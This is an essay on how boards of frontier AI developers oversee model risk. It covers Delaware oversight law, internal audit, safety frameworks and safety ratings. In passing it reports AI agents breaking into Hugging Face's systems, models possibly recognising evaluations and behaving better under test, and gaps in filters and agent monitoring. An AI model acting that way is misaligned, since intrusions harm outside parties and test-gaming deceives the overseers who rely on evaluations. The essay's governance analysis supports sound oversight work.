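Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute gives directors strong support for leaving technical matters to others. It fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions and reports from its officers, employees or board committees. Directors may also rely on outsiders if they reasonably believe the matter is within the outsider's professional or expert competence, and if the company chose the outsider with reasonable care. The protection is not limited to legal or financial matters, so a director can also rely in good faith on an engineer's account of a model's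 cyber abilities.

In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a Disney executive's severance pay, the Delaware Supreme Court listed several ways shareholders could overcome this protection. Shareholders can show that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, did not rely on the expert in good faith, could not reasonably have thought the expert competent on the matter, or were to blame for a careless choice of expert. Directors can also lose protection by overlooking something so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said.

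Not everything a manager tells the board counts as a report that directors may rely on. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company after a 20-minute oral presentation by its chief executive, who knew little about the terms. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they could not rely on the presentation.

These rules are harder to apply to AI than to accounting. People who evaluate frontier models need no licence, and respected specialists disagree about what the tests can show. An evaluator's competence may also cover only part of the decision. The UK AI Security Institute can tell a board how well a model finds software flaws, but the institute's skill in testing does not qualify it to decide how much risk to the public a company should accept.

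The statute also does not cover what directors should do when two competent experts disagree. A board that heard both and chose between them in good faith would probably have legal protection. Allen saw no evidence that Caremark's directors had been unreasonable in relying on experts who told them that the company's practices were "contestable" but lawful. That reliance helped protect the directors from liability, although the company was still convicted of a crime.

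### Exculpation and access to records

*Van Gorkom* alarmed directors because the Trans Union board faced personal liability for carelessness, even though it had not been dishonest. In 1986 Delaware lawmakers responded with section 102(b)(7), which lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. These exculpation clauses are now common, but they cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law, or improper personal benefits.

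This is another reason oversight suits depend on proof of bad faith. If an AI developer had such a clause and its directors approved a release after reading a plainly inadequate summary, shareholders could not recover damages from them for carelessness alone, even if it amounted to gross negligence. In 2022, lawmakers allowed companies to extend this protection to senior officers, but not for claims made on the company's behalf, so an officer in Fairhurst's position would still be exposed to a derivative suit.

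To show bad faith, shareholders need evidence of what directors knew, and they usually have to find it before they sue. Section 220 of the statute gives them a right to inspect certain company records. The Blue Bell shareholder built much of his case on minutes that did not mention listeria.

Lawmakers narrowed this right in March 2025. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. They can normally obtain only formal records, including board and committee minutes and materials directors received in connection with board actions. To obtain anything else, such as emails, a shareholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are necessary and essential.

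The amendments should do less to hinder claims that a board had no reporting system, because shareholders can still point to what is missing from the minutes. They may do more to hinder claims that directors ignored a red flag, since the best evidence could be an email warning them. At an AI developer, for example, staff might argue for weeks in internal messages over a doubtful test result. If the board papers contained only the final score, shareholders would have little chance of learning about the argument before they sued.

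### Business risk and breach of law

Someone suing an AI developer's directors would also face the objection that releasing a dangerous model may be legal. The main precedent concerns SolarWinds, whose software helped companies and government agencies manage their computer networks. In 2020 the company discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in its software updates. Shareholders alleged that the board had failed to oversee cybersecurity, and that the full board had not discussed the subject in the two years before the discovery.

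Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year. The board had assigned cybersecurity to committees, so it had a reporting system, even if a poor one. The shareholders also had not shown that SolarWinds broke any law on cybersecurity. Glasscock reasoned that where no law applies, a board deciding how much effort to put into preventing crimes against the company is evaluating business risk, which he called "the quintessential board function".

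Zurn relied on the same distinction in 2026. Directors may never knowingly cause the company to break the law, but they have wide discretion over business risks, where there is often no clearly correct answer and a court would judge with hindsight. Glasscock knew of no Delaware case imposing oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme one. The law firm Morris James similarly observes in *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* that the claims that survived had generally involved violations of positive law, meaning rules that lawmakers or regulators have enacted.

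As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI, so lawyers have to reason by analogy. OpenAI's decision to release Astra with a refusal rate of 91.5% on forbidden cyber requests looks like a judgement about business risk, because no statute sets a minimum refusal rate and the people most likely to misuse the model are outsiders, as the SolarWinds hackers were. But a hazard can become a matter of legal compliance once a law covers it. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so directors who knowingly let managers skip a test promised in their framework could be allowing the company to break the law.

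Loss of control is harder to classify as lawbreaking. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, they did something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. It is less clear that a company breaks the law when its models do this and no employee intended it. After a second similar attack, the directors would find it harder to say they had no warning. Boeing's directors were in a similar position after the first 737 MAX crash.

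Shareholders could argue that a dangerous model has more in common with contaminated ice cream than with the SolarWinds attack, because the model is the company's own product and can kill people. They could also cite a definition Zurn quoted, under which a red flag may show that a company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". The directors could reply that Blue Bell and Boeing were subject to detailed safety rules, whereas few such rules apply to frontier models. If courts accepted this, directors would have the weakest legal duty to monitor the newest dangers, because lawmakers would not yet have written rules about them.

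### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations with purposes beyond profit, but Delaware law gives the public no right to enforce those purposes. Under section 365 of the corporation statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them or because they have an interest in its public benefit. Someone injured by a model might be able to sue the company under tort law, but could not sue the directors for giving too little weight to public safety.

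Section 367 lets shareholders bring that claim only if they own at least 2% of the company or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's shares have been publicly traded since November 2026, so the lower threshold applies, and many pension funds could meet it. At an unlisted company as valuable as OpenAI, 2% would be an enormous investment.

Even a shareholder with a large enough stake to sue would probably lose. Directors meet their duty to balance interests if their decision is informed and disinterested, and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of exculpation, so damages are unlikely too. In practice, public benefit status does more to protect directors who delay a profitable release for safety than to force reluctant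 directors to delay one.

People other than the shareholders who could sue may have more influence over directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace directors it thinks are neglecting the company's purpose. At OpenAI, state attorneys general supervise the foundation as a charity, and California's attorney general has the company's written commitments on how its directors will handle safety. These directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions, which gives an official a clearer standard than a general duty to balance competing interests.

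### Avoiding liability and overseeing well

Delaware law supports process oversight as the minimum directors need to avoid liability. In *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the firm similarly concluded from the second Boeing ruling that the law demands a good-faith effort from directors, but "neither omniscience nor infallibility." This is sound advice about lawsuits, but the courts deliberately leave open whether such oversight prevents disasters. Strine stressed in the Blue Bell case that he was not examining how effective a board's reporting system had been.

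AmSouth's directors won even though FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that combats money laundering, had determined that the bank's compliance programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The Court of Chancery also considered the bank's controls unquestionably inadequate in hindsight. But Holland explained that a bad outcome does not prove that directors acted in bad faith.

Boeing's reforms likewise helped its directors in court, but there is less evidence that they made its aircraft safer. After the door plug blew off, an FAA audit of the company identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance. The blowout caused only minor injuries, and the new committee and reports may still have made flying safer, but Boeing's record does not show what would have happened without them.

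Courts have good reasons to set a low bar, since they are deciding whether individuals should pay for a company's losses. A board deciding how to oversee a frontier model has much more to consider. Derivative suits compensate the company, so harm to outsiders matters only to the extent that the company loses money from it, and a catastrophe could do the public far more damage than any developer could pay for. Directors could discuss the model's evaluations every month, record their questions in the minutes and fully meet their legal duty, even if those evaluations were too weak to detect the ability that caused a catastrophe.

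## What a sound risk process is and how a board checks it

Directors who want to do more than satisfy Delaware law must judge whether the company's risk process is a good one. The case for process oversight assumes that they can do this without technical knowledge, which is only partly true. A generalist can find out whether a process exists and, with some help, whether staff follow it, but will find it much harder to tell whether the process works.

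### The parts of a risk process

A risk process is a company's routine for finding out how its products could cause harm and deciding what to do about it. Staff identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and compare the estimates with a tolerance, the most risk the company is willing to accept. They choose safeguards to bring the risk within that tolerance. Someone then decides whether to go ahead, and staff monitor what happens.

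To check how well staff identify hazards, a director can ask who drew up the list of hazards, which ones they considered but left out, and which incidents led them to add to it. Directors can also suggest hazards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate and test its models' answers. A director from any business that uses contractors might have asked what the contractors could do with the models. But few outsiders would have thought to ask whether a model can tell a test from real use and behave better in the test.

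A director can learn a good deal about the estimates from names and dates, such as whether the testers examined the version that the company plans to release, whether anyone other than its developers ran the tests, and whether last year's predictions came true. But the whole estimate may depend on whether a test was hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability, which is a technical question.

Setting a tolerance is less technical, because it means deciding how much danger to accept on other people's behalf, and engineers have no special authority on that. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board must approve any change to the policy, including its capability thresholds. In 2026 the company changed its threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons from models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them to models that can "functionally substitute"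 for scarce human experts. Anthropic reported in August that its models might give these people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Any director could see that the company had raised the threshold and that its models might have met the old one. But to judge whether the new threshold is right, a director would have to know whether a shortage of experts is what stops people from making these weapons.

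A director can check that each serious hazard on the list has at least one safeguard, with a named person responsible for it and recent evidence that it works. It takes more knowledge to tell whether a determined attacker could get past a safeguard, or whether two seemingly independent safeguards would fail for the same reason.

Directors' business experience is more useful for examining the decision itself. They can see who made it, what those people had read, and whether anyone objected. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that anyone who overrides a pause should record their name and reasons before the release. He would also have the finance chief calculate how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash and its obligations to customers, so the board knows before a launch whether the company could afford to stop it.

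To check monitoring, a director can compare how long a problem lasted with how long staff took to fix it once they knew. In April 2026, after a tip from an outsider, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to its models. It contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the contractors' way in had been open for several weeks. A director could see from these times alone that the company responded quickly but was slow to notice the breach.

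### Existence, operation and effectiveness

The easiest check is whether a risk process exists. A director can read the safety framework, see who is responsible for each part of it, and confirm that the board has a safety committee. Anthropic also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It has two frameworks, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53. Directors should know which promises are in which document, because breaking one in the compliance framework is more likely to be illegal.

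Operation means that people do what the documents describe, every time and everywhere. Anthropic has filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the contractors' platforms. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs that would have let reviewers notice.

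When Anthropic discovered the gap, it used one of its models to search all affected conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, but most of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, but that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In October 2026 outside reviewers found a similar gap at OpenAI, where monitoring of internal AI agents was incomplete.

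A director could have helped find the gap at Anthropic without understanding how the filters work. The director could have asked for a list of everyone who could use the models, and for proof that somebody had recently sent a forbidden request by each route and seen the filter block it. The hard part is thinking to ask, and Anthropic's own specialists had not thought of it in February.

A process is effective if it keeps risk within the tolerance when everyone follows it. In the section of the February report on the risk that models would automate AI research, Anthropic based part of its argument on a survey about how people used its model. A director checking the process's operation would have found that staff had run the survey and reported the results. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The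 reviewers thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. A director who had commissioned market research might have noticed those faults, but the reviewers also relied on METR's earlier research into how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, which a generalist would be unlikely to know. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been correct, but its directors would have been relying on an argument that specialists found weak.

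Directors in older industries can partly avoid such arguments by looking at results, such as an airline's incident rate. But a frontier developer that has never had a catastrophe may have excellent safeguards, or it may not yet have met a capable attacker. Its directors therefore depend on tests, and on experts' arguments about what the tests show. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that models might recognise evaluations more often than the company believed. Only a specialist could find out how much that would weaken the test evidence.

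### How an ordinary release reaches the board

Before each release at Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team looks for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and other specialists assess other risks. Under the version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of implementing the policy) make the final decision on whether the company's risk report is adequate and whether its development and release plans can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and colleagues' comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The reports come out every three to six months, not with each model, but Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

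Anthropic's board normally hears of a decision after management has made it, although the board must approve some risk reports. Its safety and risk committee helps oversee model safety, but Sharma thinks investors should ask how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement. Directors can overrule the chief executive under their general authority, but customers may already be using the model by then. Anthropic can withdraw a model that runs on its own systems, but it cannot undo what people have already done with the model.

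The Responsible Scaling Officer approves release decisions, interprets the policy, oversees its implementation, and receives reports that someone has broken it. The board needs someone else to check this work, however conscientious the officer is. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the board can use it to judge the process's operation but not its effectiveness. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had properly drafted, approved and shared the February report without noticing that it left out the contractors.

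At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards before the chief executive or a delegate decides. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release. Stokel-Walker explains that the October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general makes this power explicit. The committee is therefore in a stronger position than Anthropic's, whose published role is to help with oversight.

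The chief executive makes the final decision, however, so a release can go ahead if OpenAI's committee does nothing. The committee must therefore hear about a planned release early enough to act. OpenAI released Astra two days after concluding that the safeguards were good enough, and part-time directors could hardly examine the evidence in two days unless they had followed the testing through August. Outsiders cannot tell whether the directors had done so. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company like OpenAI is governed because it does not have to publish much.

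Directors at either company can test the route by choosing a past release and asking for its file. The file should show which version staff tested, what the specialists recommended, whether the chief executive followed their advice, and when the committee received the papers. If the papers arrived the night before the launch, the committee had no real chance to intervene. This might take an afternoon and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

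On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Management at a frontier developer will evidently sometimes stop on its own initiative, but the announcement does not show whether Anthropic's board could make an unwilling chief executive do the same.

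### Internal audit

Directors cannot trace many decisions themselves, so most large companies give the work to internal auditors. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that these auditors evaluate a company's risk management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. The chief risk officer, the executive in charge of managing risk, tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the risk officer, for example by reporting that "their method for evaluating risks is flawed".

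*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps of internal auditing. The auditors learn how the company works, identify its main risks, and list everything they could examine. They then propose a plan for the coming months, and once the board approves it, they carry out the audits and report their findings. Because directors approve the plan, they can send auditors to areas that management would not have chosen. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview people and read documents to find out whether staff follow the safety framework.

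Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects into three levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities, and filters on the model's answers, are reliable | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | Less quickly | Medium | Medium |
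| Governance | Who decides, how concerns move upward, and who oversees the decision | Slowly | Low | Low |

Audits of the AI models cost the most, and they address the technical questions that directors are least able to answer. A board that wants to save money or avoid arguments with management will be tempted to skip them and order only governance audits, which are the cheapest but cover matters that directors could largely check for themselves.

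Audits are also hard to time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so three could appear between one annual audit and the next. They suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies. Auditors do better work if they can see code, logs and test results, but each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Developers could limit this risk by giving auditors different levels of access or having them work in a secure room.

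Audits also slow a company down. Schuett expects researchers and executives to find auditors annoying, and thinks a serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months. He argues that the delay might benefit the company, because rushed releases can be expensive. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

Internal auditors are supposed to be independent of management, but senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. An auditor who hopes for a management job, or whose budget depends on the finance chief, has a reason to soften a finding. The board can reduce this pressure by taking charge of hiring, paying and dismissing the head of audit, and by meeting that person without managers present.

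A shortage of skilled auditors is harder to overcome. Internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, and Schuett found few candidates who also knew AI. He suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. Either way, a generalist board still has to judge whether the auditors are competent, but it does this once, when it chooses them, rather than with every test result.

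AI could do some of this checking. For its August report, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and described the draft as candid and largely faithful, but one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair and published the report anyway. A board could use such reviews to decide where human auditors should look, but it should not treat them as independent, because the model was reviewing its own developer's assessment of models like itself.

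Outside reviewers can have skills that auditors lack, but management may control what they see and publish. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the August report, and Anthropic could veto publication. The company asked for no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but a board should not have to depend on management's goodwill for that. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could learn much more than someone reading a report, and their findings would be most useful to directors if they could take them directly to the board.

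Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may be more likely to invest in it. There is no comparable evidence for frontier developers, none of which appeared to have an internal audit function when he wrote. Late in 2025 Gomez and colleagues still found little sign that anyone was checking these companies' governance as a whole.

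### When checking becomes a ritual

Critics of auditing doubt that more of it would help. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits can become rituals that reassure people without revealing much, partly because organisations reshape their work to make it easy to audit. Power also worried that being seen to have an audit may matter more to a company's reputation than what the auditors find, and Schuett applies this worry to internal audit. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec similarly argued that companies can use compliance programmes to reduce their legal liability and look responsible, even though the programmes may do little to prevent misconduct.

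Krawiec's argument is more worrying under Delaware law, because courts there give directors credit for having committees, meetings and reports without asking how well they work. Schuett points out that a pause would be extremely costly for an AI developer, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. They could run every test the framework requires but choose easy versions, or write the risk assessment after they know the launch date.

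Auditors can make this kind of pretence harder by choosing decisions at random and tracing each one back to the original evidence. If staff skip a required step in one decision out of ten, auditors who examine 20 random decisions have about a 12% chance of finding nothing wrong, which falls to about 4% if they examine 30. A developer makes only a few major releases a year, so the sample would have to include smaller decisions, such as letting staff use a new model internally or exempting a customer from a filter. Auditors should also ask what changed as a result of each review. If dozens of reviews have never delayed a release, restricted a model or led to another test, directors have good reason to suspect that the reviews are a formality.

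The source of an audit sample matters as much as its size. At Anthropic, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so auditors who sampled logged conversations would have found nothing wrong, however many they read. To find the problem, they would have had to start from a list of people with access and ask to see what each group had been doing.

A company can also rehearse failures. Auditors might choose a harmless request that the filters should block and send it through every route to the model, without warning the staff who run the filters. They might slip an error into an evaluation report to see whether anyone catches it before the report reaches the chief executive. Or they might invent an alarming test result two days before a mock launch and time how long the news takes to reach the chair of the safety committee. Directors can understand the results without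 technical training, and a company can't easily pass these exercises with paperwork alone.

Rehearsals can become rituals too, particularly if staff know when to expect them or the auditors repeat the same one each year. They also cover only the failures somebody has thought of, and they are better at testing whether a control is running than whether it is effective. If a filter blocks the auditors' request, the board knows the filter is switched on. But a skilled attacker would disguise the request, and only someone who knows how such attacks work can judge whether the filter would still catch it.

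## Judging adequacy without an agreed outside standard

Directors who cannot judge the technology need something outside the company to compare its risk process with. Otherwise the people they supervise also set the standard, and a process that is too weak could pass every audit.

Directors can use a standard set outside the company to judge whether its risk process is adequate. A bank's directors, for example, can compare its capital with a legal minimum. Bank and airline boards have such standards, while an AI developer's board mostly lacks them. This difference matters because advocates of process oversight often cite banks and airlines as businesses whose boards manage without technical expertise.

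### Yardsticks in older industries

In accounting, outside bodies write the rules and licensed auditors check whether a company's accounts follow them. In the United States, a public oversight board also inspects the auditors of listed companies. A director can therefore learn that the company has overstated its revenue without working it out personally. Accounts share a common unit, money, and the rules draw on centuries of practice. The system still fails sometimes, as when Enron's auditors approved accounts that hid much of its debt.

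The international Basel rules require a bank's common equity, roughly the money its shareholders stand to lose, to equal at least 4.5% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Regulators could set this minimum because banks had long records of which loans went bad, and accounting rules already defined a loan and a loss. But Silicon Valley Bank had about 12% by this measure at the end of 2022 and collapsed the following March. It had lost billions of dollars on bonds as interest rates rose, and the rules let it leave those losses out of the calculation.

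Aircraft regulators used accident records to set a numerical limit on failures. They estimated from the records that there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that failures in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident caused by system failure per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided the allowance among them, which limited each failure to about once in a billion flight hours.

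Engineers still have to decide which failures the limit applies to. Boeing classed a malfunction of MCAS, the flight control system involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would respond within seconds. The strictest limit therefore did not apply, and US regulators certified the aircraft.

Nuclear power is the closest comparison with frontier AI, because meltdowns are too rare to estimate their rate reliably by counting them. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission nonetheless set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. It also uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

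To estimate whether a plant meets the benchmark, engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage the core and multiply the probabilities of the steps in each one. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and its backup systems then fail one time in 1,000, that sequence should occur about once in 20,000 years. Engineers know many of these probabilities fairly well because similar pumps, valves and generators have run for decades. But they can still leave something out. The Fukushima plant in Japan was prepared for a tsunami of less than six metres, but the one that struck in 2011 was more than twice as high.

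Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a frontier model. There are no long records of how often a filter and a monitoring system both fail against a determined attacker, and each new model may fail in ways that earlier ones did not. No public body licenses evaluators, and they have no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous a model is.

### What AI standards and laws require

Outside auditors can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, as they have Anthropic. They check that the company has an AI policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibility, audits its own management system and corrects any problems it finds. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a management system exists and some evidence that staff use it. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified companies could test the same model, reach opposite decisions about releasing it, and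 both keep their certificates.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST states that the framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate, and NIST does not certify companies that use it. Directors can take useful questions from the framework, but it does not give them a pass-or-fail test for their company.

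The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to an agreed outside standard. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that accept its safety chapter must define measurable levels of risk, justify the limit they set, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Gomez and colleagues point out that a signatory must also make the board or an equivalent body responsible for providing assurance about its risk management.

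The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but under the code it must explain its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission can fine developers that break the Act. An official who sees several companies' reasoning could notice that one has accepted far more risk than the others. Over time, regulators' decisions might form a common standard, much as court rulings do. Until then, a director knows only that the company has given regulators its reasons.

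California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. One developer might accept a one-in-ten chance and another only one in a million, and both could probably comply if they described their approach honestly and kept to it.

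SB 53 and the EU code both rely heavily on what companies write in their own frameworks, so how well either works depends a lot on how good those frameworks are.

### What twelve developers promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve developers' frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, all then at the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework did not mention it, to 100%, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

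The median overall score was 18%, and even the best framework scored only about a third of the available marks.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Board risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 10% or less | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less | 10% |
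| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 10% or less | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 90% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% or less | 0% |

Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee that oversees risk. OpenAI scored 90% because its committee can demand information and the board can reverse management's decisions. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, scored zero on internal audit. A director can act on findings like these without technical knowledge, because missing audits are easy to recognise and other industries have long known how to run them.

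The gaps in risk analysis are harder to fix. No developer stated its risk tolerance in terms of both the severity and the likelihood of an outcome. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. No developer scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate. These gaps help explain why it was hard to judge whether Astra's refusal of 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests was good enough.

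Vague promises are also hard to enforce. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but a company that promised only that it "may" pause can continue without clearly breaking that promise. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

A high score would not have proved that a company was safe. The researchers checked whether a framework described a practice, not whether the practice was good, so a developer could earn marks for a capability threshold that was far too high. They also judged only the published frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework says. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

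Several frameworks have changed since the study. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions by June 2026. The institute's reviewers found that some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. They found no board power over releases in Meta's framework and no internal or external audit mechanism at Google DeepMind. The Anthropic framework that Stelling and colleagues scored did not mention a board safety and risk committee, but the company now has one.

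### Why ratings of the same company disagree

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known ratings of AI companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

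Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grade companies against absolute standards instead of on a curve, so every company can do badly. That makes the index more useful to a director than a ranking, but a C+ does not correspond to any probability of catastrophe. Letter grades can also make small changes look large. OpenAI had a C+ in the 2025 index and fell to a C seven months later because its average slipped from 2.31 to 2.28.

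A company's rating can depend heavily on what the raters count. In December 2025 the institute gave Google DeepMind 2.08 points and Meta 1.10, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, by 21% to 20%. Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' frameworks. Meta's described in more detail how disasters might unfold and how the company would monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The institute also considered factors such as safety research and models' performance in safety tests, where Google DeepMind did better.

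Both ratings could be right. A Google DeepMind director who read both might conclude that the company was doing more than Meta but had promised less, which would make it easier for management to stop.

Ratings from different periods can diverge even more. LCFI's *AI Safety Policies*, an earlier assessment from a University of Cambridge research centre, gave Microsoft 75% for meeting many recommended practices. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 18%, using different documents and a standard modelled on industries with decades of experience. A management team that wanted to reassure its board could truthfully quote the higher figure.

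A safety rating may also measure a model's behavior instead of its developer's governance. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model could score very well on it even if its developer's board had no safety committee. Before relying on any rating, directors should ask what the raters examined and whether they saw anything the company had not chosen to disclose.

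### A standard that the company can rewrite

Developers can also change the frameworks that others judge them by. METR found that published frameworks commonly include plans for updating the policy. These plans make sense because a rule written for last year's models may be useless for next year's, but a company may also be tempted to relax a rule just as following it becomes expensive.

Anthropic made the most prominent change on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. The new version dropped that description and separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what competitors did from its recommendations for the whole industry.

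Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were unlikely to impose the same rules on everyone. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later models, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable governments.

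A member of Anthropic's board defended the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive also argued that keeping unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's directors could approve changes to the policy, so the people responsible for holding management to the standard could also loosen it.

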